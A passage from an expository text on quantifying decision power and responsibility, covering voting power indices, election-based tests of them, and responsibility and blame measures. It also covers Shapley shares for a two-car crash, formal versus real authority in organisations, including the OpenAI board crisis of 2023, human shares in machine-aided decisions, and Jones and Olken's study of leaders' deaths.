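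Felsenthal and Machover argue that Penrose's index measures a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik's estimates the member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The sociologist James Coleman had objected to Shapley and Shubik's approach in 1971, because a committee usually decides whether to do something, and the consequences cannot be divided among those who voted for it. The consequences of a missile launch cannot be divided in this way, so Penrose's measure seems the better starting point for decision leverage.

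The Shapley-Shubik index can, however, be read as a chance of being pivotal. If all members have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is drawn at random with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then each member's chance of being pivotal equals her Shapley-Shubik index. Members tend to vote alike under this assumption because they share the same probability of voting yes. This explains the gap in the Security Council. All five permanent members are likely to agree only when a proposal is widely popular, and such a proposal will rarely be exactly one non-permanent vote short of passing.

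Coleman also split Penrose's measure in two, which is useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A member's power to prevent action is the chance that she is pivotal given that the proposal passes. Her power to initiate action is the chance that she is pivotal given that it fails. With three officers who each decide by coin toss under a unanimity rule, the power to prevent is 1, since any of them could have stopped any launch that went ahead. The power to initiate is 1/7, because she is the only one refusing in just one of the seven combinations that fail. If any one officer can launch alone, the two values are swapped. Penrose's measure is 1/4 under both rules, so it can't be used to tell whether each officer can block a launch or order one alone.

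*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) shows that both indices have counterparts in engineering. Penrose's measure is identical to Birnbaum's importance measure for a system whose components each work half of the time, and the Shapley-Shubik index is identical to a measure by Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan.

### Testing the indices against elections

The assumption that people vote like tossed coins can be checked against election results, because it implies that large elections should be much closer than small ones in percentage terms. In a million coin tosses, the share of heads nearly always falls between 49.9% and 50.1%. With n voters, the typical percentage margin should be proportional to 1/√n, and each voter's chance of being decisive should be about 0.8/√n.

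Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on the results of US presidential elections in each state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to n raised to some power. Coin-tossing predicts a power of −0.5, and a power of 0 would mean that margins do not depend on size. The best fit was −0.16. They did the same for both chambers of US state legislatures, for the US House of Representatives and Senate, and for national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. Every estimate was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

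The likely reason is that voters respond to the same events. A recession or a scandal moves millions of votes in one direction and carries large electorates away from 50% as easily as small ones. Gelman and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, removing each year's national swing, and shuffling the districts at random into imaginary states. The districts in these states no longer tended to move together, and the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing predicts.

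If margins hardly depend on the size of the electorate, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of voters. Each vote in a state with a hundred times as many voters is then about a hundredth as likely to be decisive. If people voted as if tossing coins, it would be about a tenth as likely. Penrose recommended that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. On Gelman and colleagues' evidence, close to a hundred times as many would be fair to individual voters. Gelman and colleagues also reject Banzhaf's claim that the Electoral College favours voters in large states.

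Supporters of the indices reply that an index describes a rule and was never meant as a forecast. Felsenthal and Machover had made this defence a year earlier, against other critics who complained that the indices ignore diplomacy, alliances and preferences. They agree that an index does not measure the actual power of known voters on a known issue. They think its main purpose is to help people design constitutions, and that the designers should deliberately ignore what they know about the current members. On this view, equal voting power is like equality before the law, which does not guarantee that everybody will do equally well in court.

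Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, and nobody proposes giving Utah extra votes because it is far from the national average. But they think a general rule should at least be right on average. They also point out that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can assume that neighbours tend to vote alike. Gelman and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for large electorates, because it would be strange to build into a constitution an assumption that fails in every set of elections they examined.

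It is less clear how much this matters for small bodies. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants with different blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power each block gave its holder, but other indices and the share of votes did not. The experimenters designed the chat rooms to remove most political forces other than vote-trading, so the result supports the indices in roughly the conditions they assume.

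Gelman and colleagues set the Shapley-Shubik index aside because they treat it as a measure of shares in a prize, but it fits their data better than Penrose's measure does. With n equal voters under majority rule, each voter's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/n. For 101 voters, that is about 0.01, compared with about 0.08 on Penrose's measure.

Neither side of the dispute thinks that an index alone can identify the most consequential decision-maker at a given moment, so any evidence about how people will vote should go into the calculation, as it did for the three officers. Suppose a forecast for an election with 10,000 voters gives one side 52%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The chance that a given vote is decisive is then about 0.001, against 0.008 if the voters tossed coins. An index is useful before anyone knows who will hold the seats. It can also be used to find a seat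 like Luxembourg's, whose holder cannot affect the result however the others vote.

### What mathematics guarantees

In a finite group with a finite number of options, at least one member always has the highest leverage, but that leverage may be too small to matter. If 101 voters each decide by tossing a coin, they all tie for the highest leverage. That leverage is about 0.08 under majority rule but only 1/2¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) under unanimity, where each voter has practically no influence.

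So it would be useful to know when somebody must have a reasonable amount of influence. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved the best-known result of this kind in 1988, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*. It concerns rules that turn n yes-or-no votes into one yes-or-no outcome, and assumes that:

1. each voter says yes with probability 1/2;
2. the votes are independent;
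3. the rule is balanced, so that yes and no are equally likely outcomes.

A voter's influence is her chance of being pivotal. By the theorem, some voter has an influence of at least c × (log n)/n, where n is the number of voters and c is a positive constant that does not depend on n or on the rule. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and can treat voters differently.

It is fairly easy to show that the influences under a balanced rule add up to at least 1, so some voter must have at least 1/n. The harder result raises this bound by a factor proportional to log n. Because log n grows without limit, no balanced rule can keep every voter's influence below a fixed multiple of 1/n as the electorate grows.

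Majority rule is far above this minimum, since each voter's influence falls only as 1/√n. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial had already found rules that come close to it. Divide 110 voters into 22 groups of five, and let the outcome be yes if at least one group is unanimously in favour. With coin-tossing voters the outcome is yes almost exactly half of the time. To be pivotal, a voter needs the other four members of her group to say yes, which has a probability of 1/16, and each of the other 21 groups to include at least one no. Her influence is

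1/16 × (31/32)²¹ ≈ 0.032.

Under majority rule, a voter in a body of about that size would have an influence of about 0.076. Changing the rule can therefore make individual voters less attractive targets for bribery, but only up to a point.

The theorem proves that an influential voter exists but doesn't identify her, and under symmetrical rules like these two, every voter qualifies. Because the general statement leaves the constant unspecified, it gives no useful number for a committee of nine. The assumptions also rule out most real cases. Unanimity, for example, is not balanced, so the theorem doesn't apply and 101 voters can all have almost no influence. The assumption that votes are fair coin flips also matters a good deal. Under majority rule with 101 voters, each voter's chance of being pivotal is 0.08 if everyone has a 50% chance of saying yes, 0.01 at 60%, and about one in 77,000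 at 70%.

### Outcomes with more causes than they need

When a committee votes 11–0, no single vote was pivotal. It would be odd to conclude that nobody had anything to do with the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how far each vote was from being pivotal. If at least k other votes would have had to change first, the voter's degree of responsibility is

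1 / (k + 1).

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5 and a given voter pivotal, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority is already pivotal, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to nearly 2 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close vote, so they are not shares of a whole.

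Degree of responsibility is calculated after a vote, whereas leverage is estimated beforehand. Suppose that before the 11–0 vote each member independently had a 90% chance of voting yes. Each member's leverage was then about 0.0015, the chance that the other ten would split evenly. Learning afterwards that a member's degree of responsibility was 1/6 would be no reason to think that an observer should have watched her more closely.

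Because k counts changes regardless of their size or likelihood, the results can be strange. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote, both on the winning side. If the first voter may divide her votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, an even split of the 1,000 votes, would make the single vote decisive, even though such a split is very unlikely.

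The number k is perhaps more useful as a measure of safety. To reverse the 11–0 vote, an attacker would have had to turn k + 1 members, which is six. Reversing a 6–5 vote would have taken only one. Even an organisation with no pivotal votes in its records can use k to tell whether its decisions were safe by a wide or a narrow margin.

The degree of responsibility also assumes that the facts are known. For an agent who was unsure of them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is her average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame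 of 1/10. If the marksmen never miss, 1/10 is also each one's leverage over the prisoner's death, calculated before the volley from what the marksmen know. The person who loaded the rifles knows who has the live bullet, and so would calculate a leverage of 1 for that marksman and 0 for the other nine.

When people act in turn, the cause of an outcome can be harder to define. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because he saw the bodyguard do this, and the victim survives. A leading definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because the victim would have died if the antidote were removed and the poison held fixed. Most people would disagree,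 since without the antidote there would have been no poison.

Decision leverage gives the intuitive answer here. The victim lives whether or not the bodyguard adds the antidote, so the bodyguard's leverage over the victim's survival is zero. However, the antidote reduces the assassin's leverage from 1 to zero. The assassin happens not to want to use that leverage, but someone guarding the victim should still care about removing it, because predictions of what an assassin will do are sometimes wrong.

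These differences between definitions also appear outside invented stories. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated games of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and compared existing definitions of causation with one that accounts for what each player was responding to. Correcting the definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility.

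### Dividing one accident between two cars

Sometimes people want shares that add up, for example to divide the cost of an accident. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a method based on the Shapley value, the general formula behind the Shapley-Shubik index. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction from different directions, and each can brake or not. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. They collide only if neither stops.

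Suppose that neither car brakes, so they are certain to collide. The calculation starts with the chance of a crash in each of four cases:

| What the cars do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 |
| Only car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Only car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Even with the best driving, the chance of a crash would have been 0.12, so the amount to divide is the avoidable part, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

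Each car's separate effect is the change it could have made alone, given that the other did not brake. Car 1 could have cut the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2, an effect of 0.8. Car 2 could have cut it from 1 to 0.6, an effect of 0.4. These effects add up to 1.2, but the cars could have cut the chance by only 0.88 if both had braked. The excess of 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4) is the chance that both would have stopped. Either car's braking would have been enough in that case, so it is counted twice in the sum.

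The Shapley method averages each car's effect over the two orders in which the cars could have stopped behaving well. If car 1 is first to give up braking, it raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it is second, it raises it from 0.2 to 1. Doing the same for car 2 gives:

- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

These add up to 0.88. Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. If car 2's brakes had been perfect, the avoidable part would have been 1, and the shares would have been 0.6 for car 2 and 0.4 for car 1. Better brakes thus make a car more responsible when it fails to use them, which seems right.

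A car's leverage over the crash depends on what the other car will do. Car 1's leverage is 0.8 if car 2 will not brake and 0.48 if it will. Car 2's leverage is 0.4 if car 1 will not brake and 0.08 if it will. An engineer who has time to send only one emergency signal, and believes that neither car is about to brake, should use the separate effects and signal car 1. She is choosing between interventions rather than dividing the avoidable total between the cars, so it does not matter that 0.8 and 0.4 add up to more than that total. With only two cars, the Shapley shares of 0.64 and 0.24 are also the leverage each car would have if the other were equally likely to brake or not. An insurer may want such figures, but they would mislead an engineer who can see what the other car is doing.

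### Which measure to use

Each measure in this table quantifies something different, so people who disagree about which one is correct are often trying to measure different things.

| Question | Measure | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose next vote matters most? | Decision leverage; with independent votes, the chance of being pivotal, or Birnbaum's importance | The rule, and how the others are likely to vote | Cole under unanimity, 0.45 |
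| Whom would it be most useful to win over, in one known direction? | Improvement potential | The same, plus the person's own likely vote | Cole under majority, 0.45, just ahead of Boyd |
| How much influence does a rule give a seat, whoever holds it? | Penrose's measure | The rule alone | Luxembourg in 1958, zero |
| How do seats compare under one rule? | Banzhaf index | The rule alone | Each of the three officers, 1/3 |
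| What share of a fixed prize could a member expect? | Shapley-Shubik index | The rule alone | A permanent member of the Security Council, 0.196 |
| Can a member block action, or start it? | Coleman's two measures | The rule alone | Three officers under unanimity, 1 and 1/7 |
| How close was a past vote to being pivotal? | Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | The rule and the recorded votes | Each voter in an 11–0 vote, 1/6 |
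| How should people divide an avoidable harm? | Shapley shares | The chance of harm for every combination of agents | The two cars, 0.64 and 0.24 |

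## Finding who actually decides in an organisation or a state

The calculations for Ames, Boyd and Cole were based on the assumption that the three officers really decide. In most organisations, an analyst has to establish who decides before calculating anything. A constitution or an organisation chart shows who has *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. Someone much lower on the chart, or not on it at all, may have *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision.

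### Why people sign what others propose

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain the gap by who has the information. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who could be a chief executive and a division manager. They can carry out one project or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and some would do serious damage. Each of the two can spend effort on studying the projects, and either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. Three things can then happen:

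1. If the chief executive is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the manager recommends.
2. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it.
3. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because a project picked blindly might be a disaster.

In the second case she has the right to refuse but no good reason to, because the project he prefers is usually worth something to her and she has no better alternative. This depends on their interests not being too far apart. She also keeps some power if he can prove facts about a project, because she can withhold her signature until he shows that the project is not harmful.

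Let E be the chance that she is informed and e the chance that he is. If her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB,

minus the cost of her own time. It might seem that she should study as many projects as she has time for. But the more often she is informed, the more often she overrules him, and the less reason he has to look for projects at all.

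For example, suppose B is £100,000 and α is 0.8. The manager has a 90% chance of being informed if she never looks into the projects herself, and this falls in proportion as she looks more often. If she never looks, she can expect 0.9 × £80,000 = £72,000. If she is informed half of the time, his chance drops to 45% and she can expect

0.5 × £100,000 + 0.5 × 0.45 × £80,000 = £68,000.

The superior has done more work and is £4,000 worse off. Looking would leave her better off only if she were informed more than about 61% of the time. If her subordinate's favourite option were worth only £50,000 to her, she would get £45,000 without looking and about £61,000 by looking, so she should look. A superior who signs nearly everything may therefore be lazy, or she may have sensibly decided that her subordinate's initiative is worth more than her control.

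Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that move real authority down the hierarchy without changing the organisation chart. A superior may have too many subordinates to follow what each is doing, a decision may be urgent, or several superiors may have to agree before any of them can intervene. Directors who start work only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it because they have no time left to do anything else.

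The subordinate also influences how much the superior knows. In one version of the model, the subordinate can give his superior information that would make her own investigation easier. If her favourite project is worth 30% as much to him as his own, and he has a 45% chance of being informed, he does better by keeping quiet, because helping her would mostly help her overrule him. A file that contains no disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the person who signed it made the decision.

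Real authority differs from decision leverage, however. A chief executive who always signs what her manager proposes could still refuse. Given what she knows, she expects approving his project to be worth £80,000 and rejecting it to be worth nothing, so her leverage is £80,000. The manager knows which project is best for her (£100,000) and which is worst (a loss of £200,000, say), and if she can't check, he can get her signature on either, so his leverage is £300,000. She still belongs on the list of people to protect, but he should rank above her.

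### Position, reputation and the record of decisions

Social scientists have looked for the people with real authority in three main ways. The simplest is to list the holders of the top positions. The sociologist C. Wright Mills did this for the United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). He identified the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the federal executive, and argued that they formed a connected elite who came from similar backgrounds and moved between these institutions. The method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it assumes that people in high positions use their formal powers, which is what needs to be shown. Aghion and Tirole describe a chain in which shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

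Floyd Hunter, another sociologist, relied on people's opinions of who had power. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), he collected more than 175 names of prominent people in Atlanta and had a panel of 14 judges narrow them down to 40. He then interviewed many of the 40 and asked each to pick the ten people on the list they would choose to decide on a major project for the city. He concluded that a small circle of businessmen set policy and that elected officials largely carried it out.

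Asking people who holds power can identify someone with no office, whom Mills's method would miss. But people asked to name the ten most powerful residents will give ten names even in a city where nobody dominates. Their answers also show only what they believe about power, and they may still name someone who has lost it.

Robert Dahl, whose 1957 definition of power is close to the formula for leverage, wanted evidence from actual decisions. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He counted a success for people when their proposal went through or they blocked somebody else's, and a defeat when their own proposal failed. Different people were influential in each area, with the mayor as the main exception. The city's social and business elite had much less influence than a study like Hunter's would have suggested.

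Dahl's evidence is better than a list of reputations, but someone who proposes only what would pass anyway will have many successes, like the chameleon in his work on the Senate. Estimating leverage also requires asking what would have happened to each proposal without that person.

*Two Faces of Power* (Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, 1962) makes a different objection, that people also exercise power by keeping matters from coming up for decision. In one example, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing when the moment comes. He may fear seeming disloyal or expect a committee to shelve the proposal. A researcher who read the minutes would find no conflict and no sign of anyone's power.

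The definition of leverage covers power over the agenda. Suppose a council would pass a limit on factory smoke with probability 0.6 if it voted on one, and the chair alone decides whether it votes. Her leverage over the limit is 0.6. If she keeps the limit off the agenda, Dahl's method gives her a score of zero because there is no decision to trace.

The objection is right but hard to act on, because the list of things a council did not discuss is endless. It seems best to look for non-decisions that left some trace, such as a withdrawn draft, an unanswered petition, or a person who can explain why they never raised a complaint. The three methods work better together, because positions give a first list of candidates, reputations add people without a title, and past decisions show which of them made a difference.

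### Decision units in foreign policy

Hermann and Hermann (1989), in *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, give a more systematic procedure for governments. They look for the *ultimate decision unit* on a given issue, which is the person, group or set of actors that can commit or withhold the government's resources and can also ensure that nobody else in the government can openly reverse the decision without significant negative consequences. The unit need not be at the top of the government. If a lower body works out a decision and a higher one approves it without seriously examining the alternatives, the lower body is the unit.

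The procedure has 14 questions, starting with what problem the government faces. The rest lead to one of three answers:

- *A predominant leader.* One person can commit resources whatever others think, and actually uses this power on the problem at hand. Someone who has the power but takes no interest in foreign affairs, drops out after setting the general direction, or gives selected colleagues a veto does not count.
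- *A single group.* Everyone whose support is essential belongs to one body, such as a cabinet or a politburo, and the government does not need approval from outside.
- *Multiple autonomous actors.* Several people or bodies have to agree, none can force the others, and no higher body includes them all. Coalition governments are the standard case, because each party can bring the government down by leaving.

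Hermann and Hermann applied this to 25 countries between 1959 and 1968, with one expert on each. They asked the experts about things a specialist could reasonably know, such as which issues a regime faced and how its main groups and individuals were related, and worked out the decision unit from the replies. They did not ask who had made each decision, because that is often impossible to answer.

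Who decided often depended on the issue. Switzerland had six decision-making units, including the transport ministry for international transport and the finance ministry together with the national bank for international finance. In the Philippines, President Marcos decided alone on relations with Southeast Asia, but on the economy and on alignment between East and West the unit was "Marcos and the Americans", which extended beyond Philippine officials.

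The procedure also involves deciding whether to look for influence outside the unit. A leader who holds fixed views and listens only to what confirms them is a closed unit, and so is a group that agrees quickly. Outsiders have more chance to affect the decision when a leader is open to advice or a group remains divided.

To test whether the type of unit matters, Hermann and Hermann matched the units to 5,185 foreign policy events. On a scale from 1 (friendly) to 3 (hostile), decisions by single groups averaged 2.04, those by predominant leaders 1.84 and those by multiple autonomous actors 1.70. Closed units were more hostile than open ones, as Hermann and Hermann had predicted. Groups that agreed quickly relied more on diplomacy than divided groups did, contrary to the prediction that they would turn more readily to economic or military measures.

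These differences are statistically significant but small. On the published figures, the type of unit accounts for about 1% of the variation in hostility. The significance tests also treat thousands of decisions from 25 countries as independent evidence, though many came from the same few leaders. More basically, the study shows that the units the procedure picked out behaved somewhat differently, but not that it picked out the right ones. Hermann and Hermann themselves expected that detailed case studies would find fewer predominant leaders and more groups and autonomous actors.

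*People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues, 2001) later reported results from comparative case studies. The boundaries between a powerful leader, a single group and a coalition proved hard to draw. Hermann, Stein and colleagues point out that a decision may really be collective if a group is present throughout a powerful leader's deliberations, and that coalition representatives who meet continuously may be better described as a single group. The questions are still useful as a checklist, especially those about whether a powerful person is using their power and whether anybody outside the room has to agree.

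### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. He assumes that each veto player accepts any change that brings policy closer to what it wants.

Suppose a tax rate is 30%, and one veto player wants 20% while another wants 26%. The first prefers any rate between 10% and 30% to the present one, and the second prefers any rate between 22% and 30%, so they can agree on anything between 22% and 30%. A third veto player who wants 24% would accept any rate between 18% and 30%, so adding her doesn't change what can pass. If she wanted 35% instead, she would reject every cut, and the rate would stay at 30%.

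The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how easily a government can act, because the distance between the veto players' aims also matters. In the deadlocked case, the player who wants 35% has all the leverage over whether the tax falls, since the other two would agree to a cut. If a second player also wanted 35%, neither would have any leverage alone, because the other would still block the cut.

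Finding the veto players takes some care, because a formal veto may be unused or open to override. British bills need royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. An American president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each chamber of Congress can override the veto. Veto-player analysis also concerns changes to existing policy, so it is little help in identifying a person who can act alone before anyone else can object.

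### OpenAI in November 2023

Formal and real authority rarely diverge publicly within a few days, as they did at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the main investor, had reportedly committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

- **17 November.** OpenAI announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost the chair and resigned from the company the same day.
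- **20 November.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. It stated that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. According to press reports, more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors.
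- **21 November.** OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.
- **29 November.** OpenAI confirmed Altman's return and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

The three ways of looking for power would have given different answers. A list of positions would have identified the board. People in the industry, if asked on 16 November, would probably have named Altman. Tracing decisions would have identified the board on 17 November, and the employees and Microsoft four days later.

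OpenAI's summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, published on 8 March 2024, states that the board acted within its broad discretion but did not expect its decision to destabilise the company. The board could remove Altman, but it could not stop others from reversing the decision if they were willing to accept the consequences. By Hermann and Hermann's definition, it was therefore not the ultimate decision unit. The board, the employees and Microsoft are better described as multiple autonomous actors, because the board could appoint a chief executive, the employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them.

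The employees' power came mainly from being able to quit, not from knowing more than the board, so this is not the basic case in Aghion and Tirole's model. But Aghion and Tirole do note that a right to leave becomes important when a superior's preferred choice would impose a large loss on the subordinate.

The board had almost complete leverage over who ran OpenAI that weekend. Its leverage over who would run it at the end of the year was small in hindsight, since Altman would have been in charge whether or not the board dismissed him. The directors would have calculated a much higher figure on 17 November because they did not foresee the reaction. The board still had all its options on 20 November, but the employees and Microsoft had made it ruinous to refuse to give way, because most of the staff might then have left. The board's leverage over whether OpenAI survived was therefore probably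 higher that day than ever before.

If the dismissal needed a majority of the six directors, and Altman and Brockman would have voted against it, each of the other four was pivotal. Hardly any single employee was pivotal, because if the threat needed half of the staff to be credible, more than 300 people would have had to withdraw their signatures before any one signature mattered. Nobody can say with confidence whether the letter would have worked without Microsoft's offer, or therefore how to divide the credit between the two.

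### When a person approves a machine's recommendation

A person who approves what a computer recommends is in much the same position as the uninformed chief executive. She has the last word, but the machine may have nearly all of the information. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the human's share in such decisions. If Z is the action taken and Y is everything the machine contributes,

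human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before one knows the machine's output, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

Suppose a program recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half, and a clerk follows 90% of its recommendations of each kind. She then approves half of the applications overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

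−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Her share is about 47%. If she followed 99% of the recommendations, it would be about 8%.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system in which the operator can always override the machine. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. Her share was the same whether she had to authorise each attack or only had the chance to stop it, though the model ignores the time she would need to react. Her share was higher if she and the machine's designers weighed mistakes very differently, because she then had reason to distrust its recommendations. With a machine three times as good as she was, it rose from below 10% to between 40% and 50%.

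These calculations assume a rational operator who makes the best use of all the information. Without that assumption, the formula can give strange results. A clerk who ignored the program and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who reversed every recommendation would have a share of zero, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable. The measure is useful for finding out whether human review adds anything in practice, but a low share is no reason to leave the reviewer unprotected, since she can still overrule the program on any loan.

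Real people also behave differently from the rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort factory items into sound and defective ones by the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Half of the students saw lengths that were hard to tell apart, and every student worked with both an accurate and an inaccurate machine.

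| Student's own accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except where a weak judge worked with a strong machine. Those students overrode the machine far too often, and this larger human share made their decisions worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. So people, unlike the chief executive in Aghion and Tirole's model, do not always defer to a better-informed adviser.

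The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about their own contribution, such as that they had relied more on the machine than on themselves. Their ratings correlated strongly with the predicted shares. People seem to notice when they are contributing less, so it is worth asking them. But the correlation doesn't show that a reviewer could tell a share of 12% from one of 46%.

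The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used on a single event, such as one ignored alarm. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for single events. One compares the conclusion a person should have reached from all the evidence with those she would have reached from her own evidence alone and from the machine's alone. Suppose 5% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent. In one case, her own evidence alone raises the chance of fraud to 6%, the machine's warning alone would raise it to 80%, and the two together raise it to about 83%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the machine's warning, so her share is very small.

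The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals 1 if she chose the action with the best expected result and falls towards 0 as the expected loss from her choice grows. But its value depends on the units, so counting the same loss in pence rather than pounds makes the choice look less reasonable.

Douer and Meyer introduce these measures with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning depends largely on how many false alarms the systems produced. That is separate from whether ignoring it made a difference, which depends on how much of the loss the bank could still have prevented when the warning came.

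## Measuring how much a leader changes outcomes

Knowing who holds real authority doesn't show how much difference that person makes. Comparing results before and after a leader leaves can mislead, because leaders do not leave at random. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom than in a recession, and fast growth makes coups less likely. Suppose growth averages 3% whoever governs, and voters dismiss any leader after a year of zero growth. Growth will average 3% in the year after a dismissal, so dismissals will seem to raise growth by three percentage points even though leaders make no difference.

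### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident. The timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy, so each death works much like an intervention on who governs.

"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excludes the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 62 had enough growth data around them. Five of those came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, leaving 57. Economic growth in the previous year did not predict when these deaths would happen, which supports treating their timing as random.

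China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. But growth did not appear to change after many of the other leaders' deaths, and a few striking cases like this one could be coincidences. Jones and Olken therefore needed to know how much growth changes by chance.

For each death, they subtracted average growth in the five years before from average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If annual growth in a country has a standard deviation of σ and the years are independent, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. In these countries σ was about six percentage points, so the typical difference is

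√(2 × 6² / 5) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

Growth therefore changes a good deal from one five-year period to the next without any help from a leader. The test statistic, J, compares the changes around deaths with this background:

J = the average, over all deaths, of (change in growth)² / (2σ²/5).

J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and higher if they do. Squaring the changes is essential because some deaths remove a good leader and others a bad one. The average change was only −0.1 percentage points, so a test for a general rise or fall would have detected no effect.

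Jones and Olken also used a rank test, which measures how unusual the change around each death was compared with changes at other times in the same country. It does not depend on assumptions about how growth normally varies. In the table, a p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if leaders made no difference.

| Deaths included | Number | J | p-value from J | p-value from ranks |
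|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Leaders with at least two years in office | 47 | 1.39 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Democratic leaders | 22 | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.106 |
| All, with the dates moved back five years | 57 | 0.84 | 0.795 | 0.446 |

The last row is a check. Nobody died on the false dates, and growth did not change unusually around them.

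To convert J into an effect on growth, let θ be the annual growth added by a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and let ρ be the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. Then

J = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ².

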